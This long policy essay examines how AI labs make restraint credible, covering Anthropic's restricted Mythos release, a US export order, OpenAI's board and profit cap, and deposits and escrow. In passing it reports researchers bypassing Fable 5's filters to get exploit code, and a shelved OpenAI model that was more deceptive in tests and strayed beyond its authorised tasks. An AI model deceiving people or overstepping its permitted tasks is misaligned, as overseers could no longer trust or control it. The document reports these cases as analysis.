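In April Anthropic said that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but that its eventual goal was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". Before then, it wanted safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less dangerous model.

Anthropic kept to the literal terms of this. It never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and the model it released in June had new filters. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had initially considered models of this class too dangerous to release, and people who remembered only that may have felt misled. But Anthropic had announced a conditional delay, so the June release was not simply a broken promise.

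It is harder to establish whether Anthropic met the condition. On 22 May, it wrote in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" them. A week later, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

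Building and testing such filters takes more than a week. Anthropic later said that it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. In an external reward programme, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. Much of this work must have been well advanced by 2 June. Perhaps the last results came in that week, or perhaps Anthropic did not want to announce a product early. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial. Anthropic had not said in advance what result would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had held the safeguards to its original standard or lowered the standard to fit them.

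### What defenders did with the head start

The restriction was meant to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Large organisations used the time well. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

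Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to send fewer reports because they needed more time. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The ledger may miss some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them. Even so, a longer restriction would clearly have helped volunteers only if someone had also paid for more of their time.

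The restriction also kept the tool from most defenders. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced capabilities. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*) that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". This is a reasonable argument for widening access, although Fable 5's filters at first blocked much of the defensive work Boehm had in mind.

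### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American users could have continued, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut down both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality.

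The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power to control chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

The US government's concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited officials' wider concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

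Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company later tested eight other models, including several older and weaker ones, and all could produce the same attack demonstration. If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. But the tests covered one technique, so they don't address the worry that foreign intelligence services might find better ones.

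Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

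According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had to make three commitments in return: to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or if circumstances changed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's "recurring flip-flopping". Because the government reversed itself within three weeks, companies can't be sure what it will enforce next time.

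The government could undo the release only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

Developers sometimes restrict a release at a government's request rather than on their own initiative. On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of approved partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company did not think the process was optimal.

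### Why access widened and prices fell

At least five explanations could account for the path from Mythos Preview to version 5.2. They make different predictions, although several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own temptation | Access widens when revenue matters most, even if safeguards and rivals have not changed | The public release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, but it kept the unfiltered model restricted |
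| Falling costs | Prices fall as the model becomes cheaper to run, with no effect on who may use it | Version 5.2 was up to 30 per cent faster and a fifth cheaper |
| Better safeguards | Access widens when filters improve, and only for the filtered version | The public got Fable and not Mythos, a week after Anthropic had called the safeguards undeveloped |
| Rivals | Releases and prices respond to what competitors offer | The base price held until November, then fell below OpenAI's |
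| Government | Access shrinks and grows on the dates of official decisions | It did so three times in June and July |

The government's effect is the easiest to identify, because access both widened and narrowed within hours or days of its decisions. Its influence probably also explains why Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations in September, since Anthropic said it was working with the government to give others access. But no government decision explains the price cuts.

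Anthropic has charged the same for both versions since June, so price and access need separate explanations. Coase's argument applies poorly to hosted models, so it doesn't explain the price cuts well either.

Competition is the best explanation for the November price cut. Anthropic kept its base price at $10 and $50 all summer. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same prices in early September, and two months later Anthropic undercut it by 20 per cent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, adds that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter and that OpenAI's programming tool was gaining ground because it cost less. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a separate reason to want more revenue. But a price cut is a good way to raise revenue mainly when customers can switch, and Forlini reports that many do.

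Cheaper computing may have helped. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the gain in speed, and a faster model often occupies its chips for less time. But a lab can also make a model faster by giving it more chips, so speed alone doesn't show that the model became cheaper to run. Abundant computing is a weaker explanation for the June price. Anthropic was so unsure of its capacity then that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks, and a seller short of capacity would normally keep its price up. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had set a high price for Mythos Preview because it expected few customers.

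Rivals had less influence on the timing of the June release, at least directly. Fable 5 outscored OpenAI's and Google's models on every test Anthropic reported, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had said it expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months. No competitor had forced Anthropic to release the model, although it may have wanted to be first. Boehm thought it did, but he was judging from outside the company.

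The remaining explanations are safeguards and temptation, and the dates are consistent with both. Anthropic may have released the model in June because its filters were finished, or because it wanted a successful product on the market before selling shares and convinced itself that the filters were ready. How Anthropic released the model is better evidence for the safeguards explanation. A lab that cared only about revenue might have sold the unfiltered model to any security company willing to pay, but Anthropic continued to vet its customers.

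The filters also let Anthropic keep its promise without giving up much of the market. They activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, so Anthropic could sell nearly everything the public wanted from the model while withholding the most dangerous part. Good filters reduce a lab's temptation to break its promise more reliably than good intentions do, but only for dangers that the lab can separate from the rest of its product. Biology was harder to separate, and Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

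Anthropic has since relaxed the restrictions in small steps. In September it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write attacks. This and other changes cut interruptions from the hacking filters by about 60 per cent per session. On 6 October it began letting security teams apply for three levels of access to Mythos and other models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes similar vetting for biologists. Each step has a plausible justification, and Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to widen access. But a lab that was gradually giving way would probably follow the same pattern, because nobody has set a point at which the widening must stop.

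Outsiders can't tell the explanations apart without knowing what each token costs Anthropic to produce and what test results it required before release. Publishing those requirements in April, and having an outside body apply them, would have settled most of the argument about June.

### A model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

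OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay cost it at most about seven weeks of any extra revenue from the better model. That could still be a lot of money in a market where customers switch quickly.

The model's faults also differed from those of Mythos, which was dangerous because it did its job so well. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so even a company with no concern for the public might delay it. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that its internal tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that it would withhold a model that worked perfectly and threatened only non-customers.

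### A capability that Moonshot removed

Moonshot took material on cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the model's weights, which would leave users free to remove any filters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

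This form of restraint has an advantage over a promise, because Moonshot gave up the skill before publication and cannot later add it to copies that people already have. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on the material that Moonshot left out.

Even after the removal, the published model did about as well in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. By that measure, Anthropic's restriction on this kind of hacking ability lasted about five months, from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Moonshot's weights in November. This was a little less than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had predicted.

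### Discoveries that two labs kept to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld knowledge instead of a product when they decided not to publish their methods for attacking some of the internet's cryptography. Digg (2026), in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, relayed a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. In their statement of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

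A published attack, like published weights, cannot be taken back. The commercial temptation to publish is smaller, because neither company sells these findings. But each gives up credit by staying quiet, and credit matters a good deal to labs that have spent the year competing to solve famous problems. If only one had kept quiet, the other could have published first and taken the credit. Their joint statement reduced that fear between them, but a third lab could still make the same discovery.

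Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Secrecy helps only while defenders replace the weak cryptography, and they need to know enough about the problem to do that. Researchers usually publish ordinary software flaws 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so the two companies will have to keep their secret for much longer than Anthropic withheld a Mythos-class model from the public.

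## Contracts and company structures as commitment devices

A lab that does not trust its own later decisions can give someone else the power to punish or overrule it. A contract gives that person a claim to money or a court order, and a company structure gives them votes, board seats or a veto. Either one binds the lab only if that person still wants to use the power when the lab is tempted to break its commitment.

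### Refunds for earlier buyers

In 1990 the economist David Butz showed how a durable-goods seller could escape the Coase conjecture with an ordinary price guarantee. The seller promises that if it ever cuts the price, it will refund the difference to everyone who has already bought.

In the earlier example, half the buyers valued a good at 3, the other half valued it at 1, and δ was 0.5. With each group counted as one unit, the seller earned 2.5 without commitment and could have earned 3 with it. If the seller charges 3 and adds a refund clause, a later cut to 1 would bring in 1 from the low-value buyers but cost 2 in refunds, so the seller keeps the price at 3. High-value buyers can see this, so they buy at once, and the seller earns 3 without paying a refund.

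The guarantee gives a seller the same incentives as a landlord, because existing customers benefit from every price cut just as existing tenants benefit from every rent cut. It is easy to enforce because the customers who would lose from a broken promise hold the contract, and anyone can see a price cut.

### Who would hold the contract for a safety promise

Most of the people a safety promise protects have no contract with the lab. A lab could promise its first approved customers a refund if it widened access, and a bank that wanted a head start on repairs might pay for that promise. But the bank would be protecting its head start, not the public. It would object to a harmless expansion as readily as to a dangerous one, and it would waive its rights if paid enough.

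The lab in the earlier example could earn 10 by admitting a third group of applicants, whose use of the model would cause expected harm of 16. The lab would bear 4 of that harm and outsiders would bear 12. Suppose a bank has a contractual right to keep this group out, and the head start this gives the bank is worth 2. The lab gains 6 by admitting the group, so it can pay the bank 4 to give up its right. The lab and the bank are then each better off by 2, while outsiders bear the expected harm of 12.

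A better holder would be one that loses when the public does, such as an insurer that had to pay the victims' claims, or perhaps a charity or a public official with a duty to protect them. American law also lets two parties write a contract that an outsider can enforce, but the two parties can generally change it until the outsider has agreed to it, relied on it or sued. Future victims of a cyberattack are unlikely to do any of these in time, because they don't yet know they will be victims.

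### Contracts that everyone prefers to rewrite

The lab and the bank renegotiated, meaning that they replaced their agreement with one they both now preferred. Renegotiation can also defeat Butz's guarantee. Once the high-value buyers have bought, the seller can offer each of them a small payment w to waive the refund, then cut the price to 1 and keep 1 − w. The buyers accept because they would otherwise get nothing from the clause.

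High-value buyers who foresee this will pay only 2 + 0.5w at the start, because they could wait for the lower price. The seller's profit is then

2 + 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 2.5

This is what the seller earned with no guarantee, whatever the waiver costs. But the plan would probably fail in a market with thousands of buyers, because each buyer would do best to refuse the waiver while the others accepted it, and then collect the full refund. A promise to many parties is therefore harder to undo than one made to a single party.

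In 1988, Mathias Dewatripont studied whether a company can deter competitors by signing a contract with a third party. Suppose a company signs an agreement with its union that would make it expensive to cut production if a competitor entered the market. Once a competitor enters, the company and the union may both want to cancel the agreement, and a competitor that expects this will not be deterred. Dewatripont showed that the agreement can still deter entry if the company has private information when it renegotiates. The union cannot tell whether the company really needs a concession or is only claiming to, so they may fail to agree on a replacement.

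A lab usually knows more about its model than anyone it has made a promise to. If the lab asks to be released, the other party may refuse because it suspects the model is more valuable or more dangerous than the lab admits. Better outside testing would make breaches easier to detect, but it would also reduce that suspicion and so make renegotiation easier.

Outsiders also need to see the contract. Michael Katz pointed out in 1991 that if a competitor cannot see a company's contract with its agent, the company will privately write whatever contract suits it best. In the simplest case, the competitor then behaves as if there were no contract. There are exceptions, such as when the company would have needed an unusual contract anyway to motivate its agent. A lab could similarly use a private side agreement to cancel a public promise.

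### A contract that the seller could replace but keeps

*Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, by Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), gives the seller even more freedom. In each period, the seller can keep the previous period's contract or replace it without the buyer's consent. The Coase conjecture still fails. However patient the seller and buyers are, the seller can earn more than it would by selling to everyone at the lowest value any buyer places on the good.

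The reason is easiest to see with the same buyers, half of whom value the good at 3 and half at 1. The seller would earn an average of 1.5 per buyer with full commitment and only 1 if the price collapsed. The following contract uses a construction from an earlier presentation by Brzustowski, Georgiadis and Szentes (2021), with δ at 0.99:

- On the first day, each buyer reports a value of 3 or 1 to the contract, which does not show the report to the seller.
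- A buyer who reports 3 has an eight-in-nine chance of getting the good that day for 1.125.
- In every later period, each remaining buyer has about a 5 per cent chance of getting the good, at the value that buyer reported.

A high-value buyer who tells the truth expects to gain 8/9 × (3 − 1.125), or about 1.67. One who falsely reports a value of 1 eventually gains 2, but the wait reduces this to about 1.67 as well, so high-value buyers have no reason to lie.

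After the first day, only one in ten of the remaining buyers has a high value. If the seller replaced the contract, it would have to find out again which buyers those are. With so few high-value buyers left, no new contract could earn more than 1 per buyer. The old contract already records which buyers have a high value, so out of every ten buyers the seller collects 3 from one and 1 from each of the other nine, an average of 1.2. Discounted for the wait, that is worth about 1.01, slightly more than any replacement, so the seller keeps the old contract.

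The seller earns about 1.056 per buyer in total, slightly more than 1. This gain does not shrink as δ approaches 1, because the contract can adjust the chance of a later sale. The theorem in the 2021 presentation concerns the seller's best equilibrium, so it does not prove that buyers and sellers will reach it.

The contract must keep the buyers' reports secret from the seller. If the seller could read them, it would offer the good for 1 the next day to everyone who had reported 1, so high-value buyers would lie and report 1 too.

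Applied to AI labs, the result suggests that an arrangement can bind a lab that is free to leave it, if leaving destroys something the lab cannot easily rebuild. For example, banks might report their unrepaired software flaws to an independent body that uses them to test a lab's model. The body would share the test results with the lab but destroy the reports if the lab widened access early. This would restrain the lab only while the information was worth more to it than early expansion. The seller in this result, like McAfee and Wiseman's, eventually serves everyone, so the result does not support a permanent refusal to widen access.

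### Handing the decision to somebody else

Instead of promising money, a lab can give the decision to people with different preferences. The inflation-averse central banker in Lohmann's model comes from a 1985 proposal by Kenneth Rogoff. In the earlier example from Barro and Gordon's model, inflation was 4 per cent and the loss to society was 8. A banker who minds inflation four times as much as the public will choose 1 per cent. People expect this, and the loss to society falls to 0.5.

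Rogoff did not recommend a central banker who cares only about inflation, because such a person would do too little in a recession. Similarly, a lab's directors should value safety more than its investors do, but directors who would never approve a release would also withhold harmless models.

Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. A government tempted to create surprise inflation will also be tempted to dismiss the banker or change the banker's instructions. If a lab's owners would earn 20 from releasing a dangerous model, and replacing a cautious board would cost them 5, they will replace the board and gain 15. Delegation helps only if replacing the board costs them more than 20. That is possible, since replacing a board can be slow and public, and may need the consent of people who don't share in the profit.

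The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's illustrates McCallum's problem. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. The next year Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, and it later spun off its ice cream business. The directors kept their formal powers, but Unilever could work around them because it owned the assets.

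The table applies McCallum's objection to five arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. One depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What they gain by changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit duty | Shareholders with enough stock | The board and a shareholder vote in which the founders have a majority | Less need to justify putting profit first |
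| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | The founders and employees together, on one reading of the share prospectus | More valuable shares, if faster releases raise profits |
| OpenAI's profit cap (dropped in 2025) | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit and the investors, under state supervision | Unlimited returns for investors and easier fundraising for OpenAI |
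| OpenAI Foundation's control and safety veto | The foundation and the attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI, with the attorneys general's agreement | Easier fundraising for OpenAI, but no share of the profit for the attorneys general |
| Microsoft–OpenAI clause on AGI (dropped in 2026) | The two companies | The two companies | A secure licence for Microsoft and more freedom to sell for OpenAI |

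### Anthropic's duty to the public

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Only shareholders can sue over this balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares. If criminals used an Anthropic model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue under this rule. Delaware law also protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

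The duty therefore permits restraint more than it requires it. It gives Anthropic's directors a good answer to shareholders who complain about the delay of a profitable model, but if the company releases a dangerous one, the directors can say that they balanced the interests and reached a different conclusion. The founders' letter to new investors has the same limitation. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, reports that Anthropic keeps the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but the company is also free not to slow down.

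### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to Rogoff's proposal. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

The trustees do not decide which models to release. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can influence a release mainly by choosing the directors who supervise the managers. This takes time, and it works only if the trustees fill their board seats. In early October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The board had three directors chosen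 by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. Zinner adds that one of the four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust may not be able to fill its majority of the board alone.

Delegation also depends on whether the trustees value restraint more than the managers do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Independence from investors is useful, but someone with no shares in a company may still agree with its managers that it has to keep up with competitors. The trust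 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed with that decision or lacked the means to prevent it.

Before the share offering, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter discuss this power in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). Fried told Gioino that the power makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear dismissal will not go too far. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier treated shareholders' power over the trust as the trust's main weakness. Fried is right that this power prevents damaging fights like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But it also means the trust can block only releases that investors would not fight very hard for.

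The trust agreement was also not public in early October. As loops points out, Anthropic's charter before the offering did not let shareholders override the trust without its consent, so the power to end the trust was presumably in that agreement. This is Katz's problem, since outsiders have little reason to rely on an agreement they cannot read.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering shifted most of the remaining power over the company from outside investors to the founders. A company owned by seven of them holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, Lichtenberg explains, the special share votes in the same proportions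 as the ordinary shares. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

Public shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to release a model faster by voting out its directors. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, have no general vote. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In McCallum's terms, the offering has moved the temptation from the investors to the founders and employees.

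The founders have a large financial interest in the company. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. A 10 per cent rise in the share price would then still be worth $400 million to each founder. Their record suggests that they care about more than money, but that reason for trusting them would not apply to their successors.

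The offering also changed the cost of restraint. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to net about $117 billion from it and a simultaneous private share sale. A company with that much cash is less likely to fail during a pause, so it can give more weight to the future. But Anthropic has also signed contracts worth about $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. Vonk reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the contracts equal about 13 years of revenue.

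These contracts are much better commitment devices than any of Anthropic's safety promises. The suppliers know what the company owes them, can sue for it, and would lose money by releasing the company from its obligations. But the contracts commit Anthropic to growth, because a lab that pauses must still pay for the computers it reserved. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers have used their contracts to pressure Anthropic, but a large bill can influence a decision even if nobody mentions it.

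Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to the public, but the shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors may admire restraint, think customers will pay for it, or expect Anthropic to give up very little. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and says that Anthropic will not slow the development of leading models on its own. Later in November, however, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, so the prospectus was not a complete guide to its behaviour.

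### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, according to a lecture by Gadinis (2026). Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Such a cap on investors' returns does not restrain a company until its profits are enormous. After that, investors gain nothing from another profitable release. The cap might therefore have mattered most when a dangerous model was worth the most, which is when reputation is least effective as a restraint.

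The cap on investors' profits was never tested, because OpenAI dropped it in October 2025 when it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Investors gained the chance of unlimited returns, and OpenAI could raise money more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares. The main loser was the public, which might have benefited from the profits above the cap but was not a party to the agreement.

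OpenAI's experience suggests that formal control may not be enough. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. The board had the legal right to replace him, but it took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 employees, whom it could not replace, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees whose shares would have lost value had a financial reason to resist the board, although many may have trusted Altman more.

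The OpenAI Foundation now appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto safety decisions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the restructuring only on certain safety conditions. One condition is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profit, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance several interests.

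Fried doubts that these rules constrain the directors any more than the old ones did. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board and that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. Directors who have approved a product for the company are unlikely to veto it on behalf of the foundation.

The attorneys general seem better suited to hold a company to a safety promise. They represent the public, can go to court, and earn nothing from a release. But they can also renegotiate the promise. Fried said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to change the conditions if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. They would then have to weigh a hypothetical danger against a complaint from a large employer. Voters may also replace them with people who have other priorities.

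Corporate structure may matter less than the people in charge. A commentary on LexBlog compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure but did not visibly resist. Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk, which the commentary attributes to the conviction of Anthropic's leader. This is only one episode, and it concerned pressure from a government, so it is thin evidence. But it fits the history of OpenAI's board, whose formal powers failed when the staff opposed them.

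### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only technology that fell short of AGI. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies described this clause over the years.

The clause restrained Microsoft more than OpenAI, which remained free to release AGI itself. It also gave both companies a reason to argue about the definition of AGI. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and an early declaration would have freed OpenAI from its partner. A later agreement reportedly tied AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check that figure, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

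In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone. But they also extended Microsoft's rights to 2032 and expanded them to cover models built after AGI, so the panel's decision would affect much less.

Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause altogether on 27 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a licence until 2032 that does not depend on AGI but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030. In return, OpenAI may offer all its services through any cloud provider. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, adds that OpenAI's products will normally still appear first on Microsoft's cloud.

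Both companies had good commercial reasons for each revision. The clause caused them few problems while AGI seemed far away, but it made planning harder as the models improved. The companies dropped it before anyone had to carry it out, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

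## Escrow, forfeitable deposits and hardware locks

Microsoft and OpenAI could drop their clause on AGI because no outsider held anything that either company needed. In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds something valuable and hands it over only under agreed conditions. For an AI lab, that could be money the lab loses if it breaks a promise, the keys needed to decrypt a model's weights, or the power to stop the lab's chips from running. The threat of losing money makes breaking the promise expensive, while control over keys or chips could in principle prevent the lab from breaking it.

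Neither Anthropic's pledge to pause nor OpenAI's announcement of its training pause included a deposit. The fullest discussion of escrow for AI restraint is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it developed very powerful AI first. The paper classes escrow as speculative, and applying it to labs rather than a country is a further inference.

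### What a hostage must be worth

Rulers once guaranteed agreements by handing over family members as hostages. Schelling (1980), in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, recommended this technique to game theorists. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business, where trading partners often protect a relationship by making irreversible, specialised investments.

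A deposit is a hostage in the form of money. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because the $5,000 forfeit is larger than the $4,000 he could still gain by going above the limit.

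Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the general condition: a hostage must be worth more to its giver than the gain from breaking the promise. This is enough if the giver is certain to lose it after a breach. But a lab might hide a breach, or persuade the custodian that there was none. Let g be the gain from breaking the promise, D the deposit, and p the probability that somebody detects the breach and the custodian then takes the money. The lab will keep its promise if

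pD ≥ g, which means D ≥ g/p

A gain of 20 and a probability of punishment, p, of one half therefore require a deposit of 40. A breach must be detected before it can be punished, so p can be low even if detection and punishment are each fairly reliable. If outsiders notice seven breaches in ten and the custodian punishes seven in ten of those, p is 0.49.

A deposit of 30 would not stop the lab from releasing the model here. The lab would expect to lose 15 by releasing it and gain 20, and everybody could work this out beforehand. Schelling notes that a penalty too small to change the choice of whoever accepts it is simply a loss, so nobody would accept it.

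A lab with some reputation to lose needs a smaller deposit. The lab in the earlier example earned 4 a year more when outsiders trusted it. If its discount factor is 0.8, its future trust is worth 16, which is 4 short of what would deter a release worth 20. If outsiders detect and punish every breach, a deposit of 4 covers the gap. If they detect and punish only half, the expected loss of trust falls to 8, leaving a gap of 12. The deposit then has to be 24, because the lab would forfeit it only half the time.

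### Where deposits go wrong

Some gains are too large for any deposit. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a promise would earn a lab $10 billion and that half of all breaches are punished. The deposit would have to be $20 billion, about a sixth of what Anthropic expected to net from its share sales in November. That is painful but possible. If outsiders caught only one breach in ten, the deposit would have to be $100 billion. Better inspection is often a cheaper way to strengthen a promise than a larger deposit.

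Patell and Guest add that a sum that seems enormous today may seem trivial to an actor that powerful AI has made much richer. They suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A lab could perhaps deposit its own shares, which would tend to rise in value as a release became more profitable.

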